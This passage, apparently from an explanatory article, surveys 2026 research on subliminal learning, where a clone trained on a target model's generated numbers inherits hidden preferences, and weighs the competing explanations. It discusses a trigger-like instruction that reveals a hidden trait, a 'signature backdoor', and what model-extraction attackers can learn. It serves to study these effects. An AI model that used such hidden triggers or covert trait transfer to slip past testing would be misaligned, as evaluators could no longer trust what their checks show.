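The effect can therefore occur without identical starting weights, but it was usually much weaker. The medians exclude clones that didn't exceed the controls, so typical increases were even smaller. For the Pythia models, the largest increases between different models often came after long training that also made the clones worse at predicting text.

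Preferences passed between different models more readily when the clone learned from the target's full next-token probabilities instead of the numbers it generated. This happened in 26 of 30 pairs. But those probabilities include the chances of animal names, which give the clone some direct information about the preference. When Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from the training calculation in a related test, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million.

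*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the starting weights matter because both models need internal structures that link the preference to the same small changes in the numbers. Models with the same starting weights share these structures, while others would have to develop them through similar training. This could explain why Tang and colleagues found some transfer between models with different starting weights, and why transfer through numbers was weak early in pretraining and rose sharply later.

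### Disagreements about the cause

Researchers also disagree about which feature of the numbers transmits the preference. In earlier experiments, shuffling the numbers across a target's answers removed most of the effect, which suggested that their order mattered. Tang and colleagues generated new sequences that matched the originals only in how often each number appeared. These preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

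*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. When the researchers removed this direction while the target wrote its numbers, the clone acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the direction to a model without a hidden instruction, its numbers passed the preference on.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile result of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. But Tang and colleagues found it when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites work in which Feng found it with every LoRA size after adjusting the training settings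 and the amount of data. The effect therefore isn't limited to LoRA, though it seems sensitive to how the attacker trains the clone.

Whether a trait shows up can also depend on the wording of the test. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen clone on numbers from a target that favoured wolves, with an introductory instruction that identified the clone as ChatGPT. When the test used the same instruction, 97.9% of the clone's answers mentioned wolves, compared with 13.0% with no instruction and 0.9% with Qwen's usual instruction. The instruction worked much like a trigger, so a tester who used a different one could have missed the preference.

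### What this means for the table argument

Subliminal learning is consistent with the argument that identical transcripts produce identical clones. The cat-loving target wrote different numbers from the control target, and its clone learned from that difference. If the hidden instruction had left every number unchanged, the two targets' clones would have had the same training data and could not have differed systematically. The signature backdoor stays hidden because it changes no answer that an attacker can feasibly obtain.

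The table filled by rolling a die has unprobed answers that are independent of the probed ones. That independence fails in a neural network because the same weights help produce many answers. An attacker who knows the starting weights can use a change in one answer as evidence about the others. The starting weights are a weaker form of structure than the delivery firm's pricing rule, since they make some unprobed answers more predictable without fully determining them.

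The accuracy formula still holds. In the digit experiment, none of the probes were digits, so traffic coverage was zero, but the clone was 75% accurate on unprobed inputs instead of the 10% expected from guessing. A ceiling based on coverage alone would have been 65 points too low.

An attacker has this advantage mainly when the target's owner fine-tuned an openly available model and the attacker can start with the same one. The owner can't then keep a preference secret just by blocking questions about it. Someone copying a proprietary model usually has to start with different weights, so the experiments with numbers suggest that much less would leak. In either case, the attacker may not notice what the clone has picked up, since a test of its arithmetic or programming wouldn't include a question about its favourite animal.
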